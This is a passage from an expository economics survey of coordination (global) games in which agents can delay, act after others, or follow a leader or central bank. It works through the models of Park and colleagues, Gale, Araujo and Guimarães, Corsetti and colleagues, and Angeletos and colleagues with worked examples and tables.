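After seeing her signal, she believes θ is normally distributed with mean x₁/(1 + σ²) and variance σ²/(1 + σ²), and she uses this belief to calculate G and L. With σ = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, the solution is x₁ = 0.90. At that signal she believes there is a 2 percent chance that the project is hopeless. She would lose about 1 if it were, so L is about 0.02. G is about 0.10, and a fifth of that is also 0.02.

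In the one-stage game with the same prior and noise, the cutoff is only 0.51. The two games compare as follows:

| Difficulty | One stage: share acting | Average payoff | Two stages: share acting early | Share acting late | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 98% | 0.58 | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 3% | −0.02 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 0.00 | 16% | 84% | 0.04 |
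| 1.02 | 0% | 0.00 | 1% | 0% | −0.01 |

At 0.95, the 16 percent who act early are far too few to make the project succeed on their own. They lose nothing because the other 84 percent learn from their participation that the project is feasible, and then all join.

Park and colleagues prove that there is only one first-stage cutoff if σ is below √(2π), or about 2.51. When the common cutoff rises, the agent at the cutoff has a higher signal, so she expects a harder project. But more of the others act early at any given difficulty, which reduces her loss if the project turns out to be hopeless. For each hopeless difficulty, the net effect on her payoff is proportional to σφ(z) − 1, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the distance from the difficulty to the cutoff in units of σ. Since φ never exceeds 1/√(2π), the net effect is negative whenever σ is below √(2π).

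The published proof omits one term. The advantage of acting early drops from 0 to e − 1 at θ = 1, because nobody follows above that point. A higher cutoff makes it more likely that θ is above 1, so the missing term is also negative and the theorem still holds.

The cutoff falls as γ rises, because late agents then keep more of the payoff. This reduces the advantage of acting early when the project is feasible but leaves the loss on a hopeless project unchanged. With σ = 1, the cutoff is 1.00 when γ is 0.57, 0.50 when γ is 0.79 and 0 when γ is 0.91. It falls without bound as γ approaches 1.

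### When the second stage raises welfare

Park and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff per agent over all the difficulties in the prior. They prove that the second stage raises welfare for any level of noise if γ is small enough, and for any γ below 1 if the noise is small enough.

Both proofs begin by holding the first-stage cutoff fixed. Adding a second stage then changes nothing when θ is above 1, since nobody joins late. When θ is 1 or less, the agents who waited now join, which benefits them and raises the final share for those who acted early. Welfare therefore rises for any given cutoff. Park and colleagues show that welfare also rises with the cutoff, up to the equilibrium cutoff, so the second stage must raise welfare whenever it does not reduce early participation.

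This condition becomes much stricter as signals become noisier. According to the indifference equation, the second stage leaves the cutoff at or above its one-stage value if γ is at most 0.58 when σ is 0.5, 0.23 when σ is 1, and 0.02 when σ is 2. Above these values fewer agents act early than in a single stage, and welfare may go either way. Park and colleagues' numerical map of σ and γ includes a region where the second stage lowers it. Solving their equations at a few points gives:

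| Noise σ | Discount factor γ | First-stage cutoff | Average share acting early | Welfare, two stages | Welfare, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 76% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 64% | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 91% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.8 | 79% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.95 | −2.2 | 16% | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The losses at σ = 2 occur because the signals are so poor that agents rely mainly on the prior, which is favourable. In a single stage, 98 percent of them act on average, so a second stage can prevent little coordination failure. With γ = 0.7, about a fifth of the agents wait, and those who then join a feasible project give up 30 percent of its payoff. Waiting also lets agents avoid losses on hopeless projects, but these avoided losses are smaller than the payoff given up through delay.

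At γ = 0.95, the second stage helps again, as it does for any σ if γ is close enough to 1. Almost everyone then waits, learns θ from the few who act, and joins every feasible project. They lose very little by waiting, so welfare approaches the maximum possible under this prior. The two cases in the theorem therefore don't cover everything. At σ = 2, the losses occur at intermediate values of γ.

The equilibrium cutoff is also lower than the one a planner would choose for the group. When θ is above 1, each additional early participant slightly reduces the losses of the other early participants, but she ignores this benefit when she decides. When θ is 1 or less, everyone joins in the end, so her timing doesn't affect anyone else. Park and colleagues note that in some cases where the second stage lowers welfare in equilibrium, it would raise welfare if agents used the planner's cutoff.

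As the noise vanishes, the comparison becomes simple. An agent whose signal is slightly below 1 is almost certain that the project is feasible and that everyone will have joined by the end, so she acts at once to avoid the discount. The cutoff therefore tends to 1 for every γ below 1. In the one-stage game it tends to 1/2. If every project with a difficulty below some level x attracts everyone at once and all other projects attract nobody, welfare per agent is

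Φ(x) + φ(x)

This gives Φ(1) + φ(1) = 1.083 with two stages and Φ(0.5) + φ(0.5) = 1.044 with one.

The gain of about 4 percent looks small because the prior includes so many projects that need no participants, and these contribute 0.899 in either game. Coordination can add at most 0.184. The one-stage game achieves 78 percent of this, and the two-stage game achieves all of it.

In Dasgupta's model, when private readings were nearly exact and c was 0.3, the threshold was 0.787 at best and depended on the cost of waiting. In Park and colleagues' model it is 1 at any cost of waiting. Coordination becomes perfect because they assume that late agents, who share the same public information, will use it in the best possible way. The improvement doesn't come from better information, since late agents learn almost everything about θ in both models.

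### Finite groups

In a finite group, the share of agents who act early reveals θ only approximately. An agent who waited therefore still uses her own signal, and her second-stage cutoff depends on who has acted. Park and colleagues leave the question of whether an equilibrium in such strategies exists to another paper. Assuming one does, they conclude in Theorem 1 that adding a second stage raises the first-stage cutoff, so each agent is more likely to act in the first stage than in the one-stage game.

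This cannot be true for every γ, because in a very large population the cutoff drops below its one-stage value once γ passes the limits given above. The proof requires a small γ for agents with intermediate signals, and even then it needs one more step.

The proof supposes that everyone uses the one-stage cutoff at the first stage, and shows that an agent whose signal is exactly at that cutoff would strictly prefer to act at once. The one-stage cutoff is therefore not an equilibrium of the two-stage game, but the equilibrium cutoff could still be higher or lower. To show that it is higher, we also need to know that the advantage of acting early, for an agent exactly at the common cutoff, falls steadily as that cutoff rises. Since the advantage is positive at the one-stage cutoff and zero at the equilibrium cutoff, the equilibrium cutoff would then have to be higher. Park and colleagues prove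 this kind of monotonicity for an infinite population, but the proof for finite groups doesn't establish it.

There is probably a simple repair. If the one-stage game has only one equilibrium cutoff, then an agent at any lower common cutoff would gain by acting in that game. In the two-stage game, the prospect of latecomers adds to this gain, and the option to wait reduces it only slightly if γ is small. No cutoff below the one-stage value could then be an equilibrium.

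Inaction is also harder to learn from in a small group. With 20 agents, such as a team of robots, σ = 0.05 and a first-stage cutoff of 0.9, the chance that nobody acts early is 32 percent if the difficulty is 0.98 and 85 percent if it is 1.02. In an infinite population, the tiny share acting early would distinguish these two cases exactly, and the agents would all join in the first case and stay out in the second. A team of 20 that sees no early action can't be sure which case it is in. The problem is worst when γ is close to 1, because the large gains there depend on almost everyone learning from very few early participants.

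### If the agents who waited are more cautious

There is some reason to assume that late agents choose the best equilibrium, since they all know the difficulty, have no conflict of interest, and would all gain if they all joined. But this is the appeal to payoff dominance that van Damme and Carlsson criticised and that global games were meant to make unnecessary. Here, making that appeal at the second stage determines the result at the first.

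To see how much depends on it, suppose that the agents who waited join only when success is already certain, meaning the early share e is at least θ. This is also an equilibrium of the second stage, because when e is below θ, an agent who expects the others to stay out loses by joining alone. The following calculation is this report's own, not from Park and colleagues' paper.

Let the noise vanish, and let x be the first-stage cutoff. An agent at the cutoff knows that θ is almost exactly x, but she still has the uniform rank belief about the early share. There are two cases:

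- With probability 1 − x, the early share is at least x. Everyone who waited then joins, and she gets 1 − x by acting now or γ(1 − x) by waiting. Acting now is better by (1 − γ)(1 − x).
- With probability x, the early share is below x. Nobody follows, and by acting now she loses the shortfall, which averages x/2. By waiting she loses nothing.

She is indifferent when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

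(1 − γ)(1 − x)² = x²/2

Taking square roots gives

x = √(2(1 − γ)) / (1 + √(2(1 − γ)))

For γ = 0.8, the cutoff x is 0.387. At this cutoff, the gain, 0.2 × 0.613², and the loss, 0.387²/2, are both about 0.075. The one-stage cutoff is 0.5, so projects with difficulties between 0.387 and 0.5 fail, although they would have succeeded if nobody had been able to wait.

In the one-stage game, the expected loss at the cutoff is also x²/2, but the expected gain is (1 − x)²/2. The two-stage game differs only in that 1 − γ replaces the 1/2 in the expected gain. The second stage therefore hurts when γ is above 1/2 and helps when it is below. Latecomers raise the payoff of a successful project to its maximum, but an agent can collect most of that payoff without taking the early risk. When γ is above 1/2, this incentive to wait outweighs the benefit of latecomers.

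The two assumptions lead to the most different results when agents lose little by waiting. As γ approaches 1, the cutoff falls to 0 if late agents are cautious, so that only projects that need no participants succeed. With optimistic late agents, every feasible project succeeds however close γ is to 1.

There is also a natural case in between. Each agent who waited could make the same uniform guess about how many of the other waiting agents will join. She then expects half of them to join and a final share of (1 + e)/2, so she joins if θ is no higher than that. This is also what happens in the linear model if late agents have private readings of early participation that are much more exact than their first signals. The same two-case calculation then gives

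4(1 − γ)(1 − x)² = 2x − 1

The left-hand side is positive for every γ below 1, so x is always above 1/2 and the second stage always helps. For γ = 0.8 and vanishing noise, the results are:

| How the agents who waited decide | Success threshold | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All join if the project is feasible | 1.000 | 1.083 |
| Join if it pays under the uniform guess | 0.573 | 1.055 |
| (No second stage) | 0.500 | 1.044 |
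| Join only if success is already certain | 0.387 | 1.021 |

Agents may not know which equilibrium the second stage will bring. Suppose they expect a public event, such as a newspaper headline, to decide whether the waiting agents all join or all stay out when both are equilibria. With γ = 0.8, the second stage raises welfare if the chance that they all join is above about one in four. With γ = 0.95, the chance has to be above about one half, because fewer agents act early and more depends on the second stage. So Park and colleagues' favourable result holds even if agents aren't certain of the best equilibrium, although they must be more confident of it when they lose less by waiting.

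In *Coordination via delay*, Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023) study a project that needs every player to participate, and everyone knows this from the start. Acting early is irreversible, and those who wait see how many others have acted. With two players, the standard theories of rational play predict success, because either player can act first and rely on the other to follow. With three or more, those theories also allow an outcome in which nobody acts, because everyone waits and then acts only if all the others already have.

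In laboratory groups of four, this cautious plan was the most common one. The payoffs encouraged caution, since acting was worthwhile only if an agent was at least 80 percent sure of success, and a project that requires everyone is the hardest kind. The result is therefore evidence against the optimistic assumption mainly for difficulties close to 1. But those difficulties matter most in Park and colleagues' model, where the cutoff is 0.90 when σ is 0.05 and γ is 0.8.

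Jin and colleagues also describe a game in which players can irrevocably take the safe option at the first stage, and waiting should lead to the best equilibrium. Anyone who intended to play safe could have done so immediately without losing anything, so a player who waits suggests that she means to act if the others have waited too. Agents in Park and colleagues' model can't send this signal, because someone who will never act and someone who is ready to join both wait at the first stage.

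Other theoretical work on delay is also divided. Larson (2016), in *Strategic Delay in Global Games*, finds that if delay is not too costly, efficient investment occurs whenever it is "worth waiting for". Chamley and Zhou (2022), in *Individual delay, Learning, and Aggregate Coordination with strategic complementarities*, find less coordination than in a single stage when waiting costs little and agents learn only whether early participation has passed a certain level. Coordination also falls here when late agents wait for success to be certain.

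## When the chance to wait makes coordination worse

In Dasgupta's project, some investors have better signals than others and are willing to go first. *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale 1995) has no such difference between players. They all know how hard the project is and see every earlier move, so they learn nothing about the project by waiting. Everyone would be best off if they all invested at once, but they may wait a long time because nobody wants to be first.

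Suppose ten firms can each invest once, in any year, and can't withdraw. Investing costs 0.6 and brings in revenue forever. Firms value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. If the share of firms that have invested stays constant, the present value of a firm's revenue when it invests equals that share. This is the linear form with θ = 0.6, except that a firm that invests before others earns less until they follow. If all ten invest in the first year, each gains 0.4.

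There is also an equilibrium in which they all wait for six years and invest in the seventh, when the gain is worth only 0.21 in first-year terms. Each earlier investment shortens the remaining wait by one year, but the others need a year to react, so they invest no sooner. A firm that invested alone in the first year would earn too little for six years and end up losing 0.02. Once six firms have invested, a seventh makes a profit whatever the others do, so the waiting ends. Since the first firm to move would lose even if the others followed on this schedule, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody ever invests.

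Gale proves that delay disappears if the number of players is fixed and the time between decisions shrinks to zero. A firm that sees five others in knows that its own investment will bring in the rest at the next date, so it has little reason to hold back. A firm that sees four others in can count on that reaction, and so on back to the start. More firms make this chain longer. In the example, the equilibrium with waiting looks like this:

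| Firms | Time between decisions | Wait | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 6 years | 0.213 |
| 10 | 1 week | 6 weeks | 0.395 |
| 100 | 1 week | 60 weeks | 0.354 |
| 1,000 | 1 week | 600 weeks | 0.119 |

When ten firms decide weekly, "nobody ever invests" is no longer an equilibrium, but with a thousand firms it is again. The relevant time is how long firms take to see and respond to each other's moves, which could be years if they can see a factory only once it is finished.

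Equilibria without delay exist in all these cases, so the outcomes in the table are possible but not inevitable. Gale therefore asks which equilibria survive in a large group when players see only how many have invested and each attempt to invest has a small chance of failing. If the first investors also make an initial loss, and having more investors never makes anyone worse off, only equilibria with prolonged delay survive. Prompt investment requires each early investor to believe that the others would hold back without her. In a large group with random failures, one investment rarely affects what the others do, so she prefers to let them go first.

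Delay also depends on when the revenue starts. If an investment earns nothing in its first period, a firm loses nothing by investing one period ahead of the others, so in the only equilibrium every firm invests immediately. Gale points out that a government could therefore speed up investment by taxing away all first-period revenue, as long as investing remained profitable.

### Putting off one's own action and waiting for others

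Waiting can mean keeping the option to act later, or acting now and waiting for others to follow. In *The Effect of Options on Coordination*, Araujo and Guimarães (2013) find that these two kinds of waiting have opposite effects on coordination.

The model has two agents at any time. One has already acted and is waiting for a reward, and the other must decide whether to act. For example, a firm that develops a technology may profit only when a later firm builds on it. If the second agent pays the cost of acting, the first collects the reward and leaves, the second starts waiting for her own reward, and a newcomer decides next. If the second agent does not act, she keeps her chance to act with probability p₀, and the first keeps her claim to the reward with probability p₁.

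Everyone sees the current cost of acting, which drifts at random from one period to the next. Acting is dominant at very low costs, and not acting is dominant at very high costs. The drift takes the place of the earlier private noise. An agent at the cutoff thinks the cost is equally likely to be above or below the cutoff in the next period, so she thinks the next agent has an even chance of acting. There is only one symmetric equilibrium in cutoff strategies.

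As the drift becomes negligible, agents act whenever the cost is below a fraction λ of the reward, discounted by one period. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, λ is 1/2, which is the risk-dominant outcome. A higher p₁ raises λ and a higher p₀ lowers it. When the steps in the drift follow a double-exponential distribution, the formula simplifies to

λ = (2 + s − s/u) / (2 + 2s), where u = √(1 − δp₀) and s = √(1 − δp₁)

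and δ is the discount factor per period. With δ = 0.99, the results are:

| Chance of keeping one's turn to act, p₀ | Chance of keeping one's claim, p₁ | Highest acceptable cost, λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.95 | Below 0 |

In the last row, agents refuse to act even when the cost of acting is zero. Araujo and Guimarães find the same for these values when the steps are normally distributed. An agent who can't lose her turn gives up little by waiting. But once she acts, she has a 5 percent chance of losing her claim each time the next agent holds back. So she acts only when she is nearly sure that others will follow at once, and they need the same assurance about their own successors. Nobody acts until the state drifts into the distant region where the reward comes regardless. Until then,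 an agent's expected payoff can be close to zero, even though the reward is positive.

The opposite asymmetry has an equally strong effect. If very patient agents can lose their turn but never their claim, they act whenever acting is worthwhile.

Araujo and Guimarães infer that a patent on a finished invention helps coordination, because it lets the owner wait longer for complementary products, which raises p₁. A patent on an idea alone protects the chance to invest later, which raises p₀ and hinders coordination. They also suggest that competition from non-banks made it riskier for traditional banks to wait, and so pushed them into securitization, the sale of bundled loans to investors. This is an interpretation of the banking history rather than a test of the model.

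Larger swings in cost lower the cutoff further, since agents may wait for a lower cost. A lone investor would do the same, so this part of the delay is not a coordination failure. *Intertemporal coordination with delay options* (Araujo and Guimaraes, 2015) again finds that agents choose the risk-dominant action when frictions are tiny, and that larger frictions inhibit coordination. So an option to delay need not do harm by itself. In the earlier model, the severe failures occur because the chance to act is safer than the claim to the reward.

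Good prospects can also discourage action today. In *Coordination cycles* (Steiner, 2008), players who invest in a project that fails may go bankrupt and miss the projects that follow. The more they expect to earn later, the more they risk by investing now, and the harder it is to coordinate.

### When latecomers join only after success

In Chamley and Zhou's model, agents again have private information, and they coordinate less when they lose little by waiting. Late agents get a yes-or-no signal about early participation, and success is least likely when that signal shows only whether the project has already succeeded.

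A simplified version of Dasgupta's project shows how this can happen. As before, the cost of acting is c, a successful late investor loses k, and first signals are almost exact. Those who wait now learn only whether the early investors were enough. If they were, everyone else joins, but the project no longer needs them. If not, nobody else joins. The investor at the early cutoff puts the chance of success at 1 − θ*. She gains k by acting early if the project succeeds and loses c if it fails, so she is indifferent when (1 − θ*)k = θ*c, which gives

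θ* = k/(c + k)

This threshold is below the one-stage threshold of 1 − c whenever k leaves late investors something to gain. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.1, it is 0.25, compared with 0.70 in one stage. In Dasgupta's model, the early share at the threshold is also 0.25, but late investors add another 0.50.

Suppose instead that the signal reports whether a fixed share m joined early, and that those who waited join after a yes and stay out after a no. A yes then brings in everyone, so a project can succeed with only m early investors, however difficult it is. The investor at the cutoff puts the chance of a yes at 1 − m, and acting early is worthwhile if (1 − m)k is more than mc. In that case every feasible project succeeds. If m is too high for this, the threshold is k + m(1 − c − k), because latecomers again join only projects that have already succeeded. With c = 0.3, the thresholds are:

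| What those who wait learn | k = 0.10 | k = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 20 percent joined early | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Whether 50 percent joined early | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Whether 70 percent joined early | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Whether the project has succeeded | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A report that half the investors have joined is harmful when investors lose little by waiting and very helpful when they lose a lot. Chamley and Zhou likewise find that their result reverses when agents discount the future heavily or the observation level is low. But the table's entries of 1.00 depend on latecomers trusting each other to join a project that still needs them. Chamley and Zhou also find that, in the favourable case, the single monotone equilibrium is unstable if agents' private information differs only slightly. A small change in what agents expect of each other could then lead them away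 from it, which Chamley and Zhou take as a sign that people may find it hard to coordinate over several periods.

Less coordination is welcome when the collective action is a run on a sound bank. In *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025), a timely alert warns agents of an impending disaster, so they have good reason to wait for it instead of attacking out of fear, even though they lose something by delaying.

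### When agents can leave as well as wait

In all these models, players who stay out can still join later, but those who join cannot leave. In other cases, players can reverse a decision to join but not a decision to stay out, as when lenders can withdraw from a project halfway through. The right to withdraw makes it safer for each lender to enter, but the other lenders can withdraw too. Kováč and Steiner show that the overall effect depends on how the two stages of a project are linked.

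Early profits may depend on late participation, for example if investors pool their profits. Late profits may depend on early participation, for example if production takes time to build up or run down. To compare these cases, suppose that each stage pays its participants the share taking part in that stage minus θ. Where there is a link, the average of the early and late shares replaces the share in the stage affected. If all noise is negligible but second signals are much more exact than first ones, Kováč and Steiner's conditions give these thresholds for joining:

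| Link between the stages | One decision for both stages | Option to join late | Option to leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early profits depend on late participation | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| Late profits depend on early participation | 0.500 | 0.427 | 0.573 |
| No link | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With an option to join late, participation can only grow between the stages. If early profits depend on late participation, latecomers raise them. But if late profits depend on early participation, each investor who skipped the first stage lowers profits in the second, and investors who expect this are less willing to start. An option to leave has the opposite effects because participation can only shrink.

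Dasgupta's project belongs in the first row of Kováč and Steiner's table. An early investor receives the bonus k only if final participation is high enough, so she benefits from latecomers. If she could also withdraw after seeing a poor early turnout, the model would need a different analysis, because the table covers only cases in which just one of the two actions is reversible.

### How the conditions combine

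When joining is final, the cost of waiting matters in different ways depending on what late agents observe and how they respond:

| What late agents learn | Waiting costs almost nothing | Waiting costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No effect | No effect |
| Early participation, through private and nearly exact readings | Little effect | Higher threshold, most of all at an intermediate cost |
| Early participation, publicly, and they join every feasible project | All feasible projects succeed | All feasible projects succeed |
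| Early participation, publicly, and they join only when success is certain | Almost every project that needs participants fails | Higher threshold in the linear form if delay costs more than half the payoff |
| Only whether the project has succeeded | Almost every project that needs participants fails | Lower threshold, but by less |
| Whether early participation passed a fixed level | Lower threshold, unless the level is very low | Higher threshold if the level is low enough, but possibly unstable |

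The first row shows Qi's result that delay without learning changes nothing. The two severe failures both occur because late agents join only when they aren't needed. A higher cost of waiting discourages delay, but it can't make up for the missing latecomers when those who wait learn only of success.

The designer of a crowdfunding page can choose between these rows. If backers lost their money when a project failed, a page that announced only "fully funded" would encourage them to wait, and nobody would contribute before the target was met. Showing the running total lets later backers rescue a project that is still short, if they expect each other to contribute.

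## When a leader or a policymaker moves first

In most of the models of delay so far, players who wait watch a crowd. In many collective actions, they instead watch one person or institution, such as a famous fund manager or a central bank. That party's move can change how many others are needed, and the players can also learn something about the difficulty θ from it.

### A large trader, hidden and seen

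Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, separate these effects in a currency attack. As before, θ is the share of all selling power needed to bring the currency down, and selling costs c and pays 1 if the currency falls. One large trader controls a share λ of the selling power, and a continuum of small traders controls the rest. All traders have private signals about θ and a flat prior. Let c be 0.3, so that without a large trader the currency falls whenever θ is at most 0.70.

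Suppose nobody sees what the large trader does, he has 20 percent of the selling power, and all signals are very accurate, though his is much less so than the small traders'. He sells if he puts the chance of success above 30 percent, so at the highest difficulty where his help is enough, there is a 70 percent chance that he sells. At θ = 0.70, the small traders succeed alone if 87.5 percent of them sell, and with his help if 62.5 percent do. Under the uniform rank belief, a small trader at the cutoff puts the chance of success at 0.125 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.30. This equals the cost of selling, so the threshold stays at 0.70. The large trader's size makes no difference here because his possible help only makes up for the selling power that the small traders lack.

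If his signal is much better than theirs, he sells whenever his help would be enough. The small traders can then count on him, and the threshold rises to

λ + (1 − λ)(1 − c)

which is 0.76. Corsetti and colleagues prove that, when all signals are very accurate, better information for the large trader always raises the threshold. A small increase in his size may leave it unchanged or even lower it, although it never falls below its level without him.

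Now suppose each trader can sell at either of two dates, waiting costs nothing, and everyone sees what happened at the first date. Small traders wait, since they may learn something and are too small to influence anyone. The large trader sells at the first date if he sells at all, because the others may follow him.

If the large trader is much better informed than the small traders, they copy him whatever their own signals are. Suppose he knows the difficulty of the attack, θ, exactly and sells only when he expects the attack to succeed. Anyone who sees him sell is then certain of success and sells too. He can therefore bring the currency down at any difficulty up to 1, so he sells at all of them. If he holds back, nobody sells, even at difficulties where the small traders could have succeeded without him.

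| Large trader's share | Hidden, worse informed | Hidden, better informed | Seen, worse informed | Seen, better informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 0.700 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 1.000 |

The table gives the highest difficulty at which the currency falls when the noise is negligible. In the last column, a trader with 1 percent of the selling power has as much influence as one with half of it, because his influence there comes from knowing more and from his choice being visible.

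A worse-informed trader whose move everyone sees can also protect a currency. With a 20 percent share, he raises the threshold to 0.76 by selling, but if he holds back, the small traders can succeed only up to a difficulty of (1 − λ)(1 − c) = 0.56. At a difficulty of 0.65, a noisy enough signal may lead him to misjudge and hold back, saving a currency that would have fallen in a market of small traders.

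After the financial turbulence of 1998, official bodies called for large funds to disclose their positions. In this model, a large fund is more dangerous to a currency if it discloses its position before the others trade. Corsetti and colleagues acknowledge that this might not always hold, because funds that have borrowed heavily may take smaller positions if they have to reveal them, and a fund that holds assets in the threatened currency would prefer the attack to fail. They also report that official studies disagreed about the role of hedge funds in the Asian crisis. The International Monetary Fund concluded that hedge funds moved after other investors, while a later study group could not reach a consensus.

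### What followers infer from an informed leader

Corsetti and colleagues consider only threshold strategies in the two-date game. In *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, Kyriazis and Lou (2022) ask whether other behaviour is also consistent with rational play. They use the linear form of the payoff. A leader who knows θ decides first. At least two followers, each with a private signal of standard deviation σ, then see the decision and choose simultaneously. No player can reverse a choice.

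The leader would never invest at a difficulty above 1, so his investment proves that θ is below 1. In the only monotone equilibrium, he invests whenever θ is below 1 and every follower copies him. This is the best outcome for all of them.

A more cautious rule, under which only followers with signals below some cutoff join the leader, is not an equilibrium. Under such a rule, the leader would invest only up to the difficulty d at which the expected share of followers joining is exactly d. A follower at the cutoff would then know that θ is below d, and at any such difficulty more than a share d of the others would be investing, including the leader. She would strictly gain by joining, but the rule requires her to be indifferent.

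This argument assumes that the followers know the leader's rule. If it is only common knowledge that everyone is rational, they may still doubt each other. For example, one of two followers might have a signal of 0.8 and think that the other joins on signals below 0.8.

| | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate of θ after the leader invests | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Chance that the other follower joins | 50% | 58% |
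| Expected share of others investing | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Her best choice | Stay out | Join |

A follower with an accurate signal is already sure that θ is below 1, so she learns nothing about the difficulty from the leader's move. She and the other follower still face an ordinary coordination problem, and she joins only if joining is worthwhile under the uniform rank belief. If her signal is noisy, the leader's move rules out many of the high values of θ that she had thought possible.

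Kyriazis and Lou prove that copying the leader is the only rationalizable outcome if and only if σ is above a limit. The limit is about 0.17 with two followers and, based on their equations, about 0.26 with four. Below the limit, both actions are rationalizable for the leader at some difficulties under 1, because he can't be sure that the followers will trust each other.

This reverses the effect that accurate private signals had in the one-stage game, because the leader's investment removes one of the two dominance regions. Everyone then knows that θ is below 1, so no follower can have a signal so bad that staying out is dominant. Elimination can start only from the good signals. It reaches every signal if σ is large, but stops at the uniform-guess cutoff if σ is small.

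Kyriazis and Lou also give the leader a noisy signal. The game still has one monotone equilibrium, which is the only rationalizable outcome if the noise is large enough. Some worthwhile projects now fail, but these failures disappear as the leader's noise becomes negligible compared with the followers'.

### A policymaker whose defence gives something away

A central bank that wants to stop an attack can also move first, for instance by raising interest rates to increase c, the cost of selling the currency short. If the bank had to set c before learning the difficulty θ, the currency would fall whenever θ was at most 1 − c, and a higher c would simply make it safer. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) lets the bank choose c after learning θ, so speculators learn something about the currency's strength when the bank intervenes.

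In a small example, c is 0.3 unless the bank raises it, and each increase of 0.1 lowers the bank's payoff by 0.1, whether or not the currency survives. Before this deduction, the bank's payoff is θ minus the share of speculators who attack if the currency survives, and 0 if it falls. Speculators see c, and each gets a private signal of θ with an error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1.

In one equilibrium, the speculators behave the same way whatever the bank does. The bank therefore never intervenes, and the currency falls at any strength up to 0.70. If the bank did raise c, the cost of attacking, the speculators would take this as a sign that the currency was weak, and that belief would offset the higher cost. Since the bank never raises c, the speculators never see evidence against this belief.

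In another equilibrium, no speculator attacks if c is at least 0.5. Intervention costs the bank 0.2, so it isn't worthwhile when θ is below 0.20. When θ is above 0.34, fewer than 20 percent of speculators would attack without intervention, and the bank prefers to tolerate the attack. Speculators who see the bank intervene therefore know that θ is between 0.20 and 0.34, where the currency can fall only if many of them attack. If each expects the others to stay out, each stays out.

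A speculator who sees no intervention infers that the currency is either very weak or fairly strong. If her signal is 0.283, θ could be anything from 0.183 to 0.383. The bank would have acted in most of that range, so only a strip of width 0.017 at the weak end and one of width 0.040 at the strong end remain. The currency will fall only if θ is in the weak strip, which has a probability of 30 percent. At that probability she is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so 0.283 is the cutoff.

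Nothing singles out 0.5 as the level at which speculators back off. Other levels give other equilibria:

| Level of c at which speculators back off | Currency falls below | Bank intervenes between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.63 |
| None | 0.70 | Never |

Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the bank has to do whatever the market expects. The result requires both signalling and a coordination problem. If the bank faced a single large speculator, he would know he could break the currency at any θ below 1, and only one outcome would remain as the noise vanished. With many speculators, several equilibria remain however accurate their signals are.

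The multiple equilibria do not depend on everyone seeing exactly the same policy, even though public information had this effect before. Angeletos and colleagues let each speculator see the policy with a small private error, and several equilibria survive, even when no observation can prove that the bank has departed from its expected behaviour. The speculators can still share any one of several views of what a high reading means, and each view gives the bank a reason to behave in the way that confirms it.

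### What an observer can still predict

An economist can make some predictions without knowing which equilibrium the speculators are playing. Angeletos and Pavan (2012), in *Selection-Free Predictions in Global Games with Endogenous Information and Multiple Equilibria*, derive these predictions by repeatedly eliminating strategies that can't be part of any equilibrium. They assume that a very strong bank would never find it worthwhile to intervene.

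In every equilibrium of the example, the currency survives if the difficulty is above 0.70. Weaker currencies are at least as likely to fall as stronger ones, even if the equilibrium varies from case to case. The bank intervenes only at intermediate strengths. By contrast, Angeletos and Pavan say that "almost anything goes" when everyone knows θ exactly.

They also predict that intervention becomes rare as speculators become better informed. If errors are at most 0.01 instead of 0.1, and speculators back off at 0.5, the bank intervenes only between 0.20 and 0.214. The currency still falls only below 0.20. Without the power to intervene, the threshold would be 0.70, so that power matters more than its rare use might suggest to an observer.

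The bank can guarantee a single equilibrium by committing to a policy before it learns θ. Angeletos and Pavan find that it would want to do so only if it expected its currency to be strong. A weak bank is always better off keeping the option to intervene, despite the resulting uncertainty.

### When a tougher response helps the bank

The equilibria in the table differ in how much the bank must do to make speculators back off. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) compares the bank's payoff across them when errors are uniformly distributed between −s and s. A bank that intervenes is worse off when the required level of intervention is higher, because it must do more for the same result. For a bank strong enough not to intervene, the attack it faces depends on what speculators infer from its inaction.

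In the example, a bank with θ = 0.5 faces no attack if the required level is 0.5, but about a third of speculators attack it if the level is 0.7. At the higher level, more weak banks find intervention too expensive and do nothing. Doing nothing is therefore a worse sign, which hurts this strong bank because it doesn't intervene either.

With noisier signals, the effect goes the other way. The higher level then mainly discourages the stronger of the banks that would have intervened. They join the banks that do nothing, which makes inaction a better sign. Lukyanov shows that this happens when

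s > (1 − c)/(2c)

where c is the cost of attacking without intervention. For c = 0.3, errors would have to reach 1.17 in either direction, which is more than the whole range in which coordination matters. For c = 0.8, errors of 0.125 are enough. A tougher response therefore helps strong banks mainly where attacking is already expensive, and elsewhere it hurts every bank whose payoff it changes.

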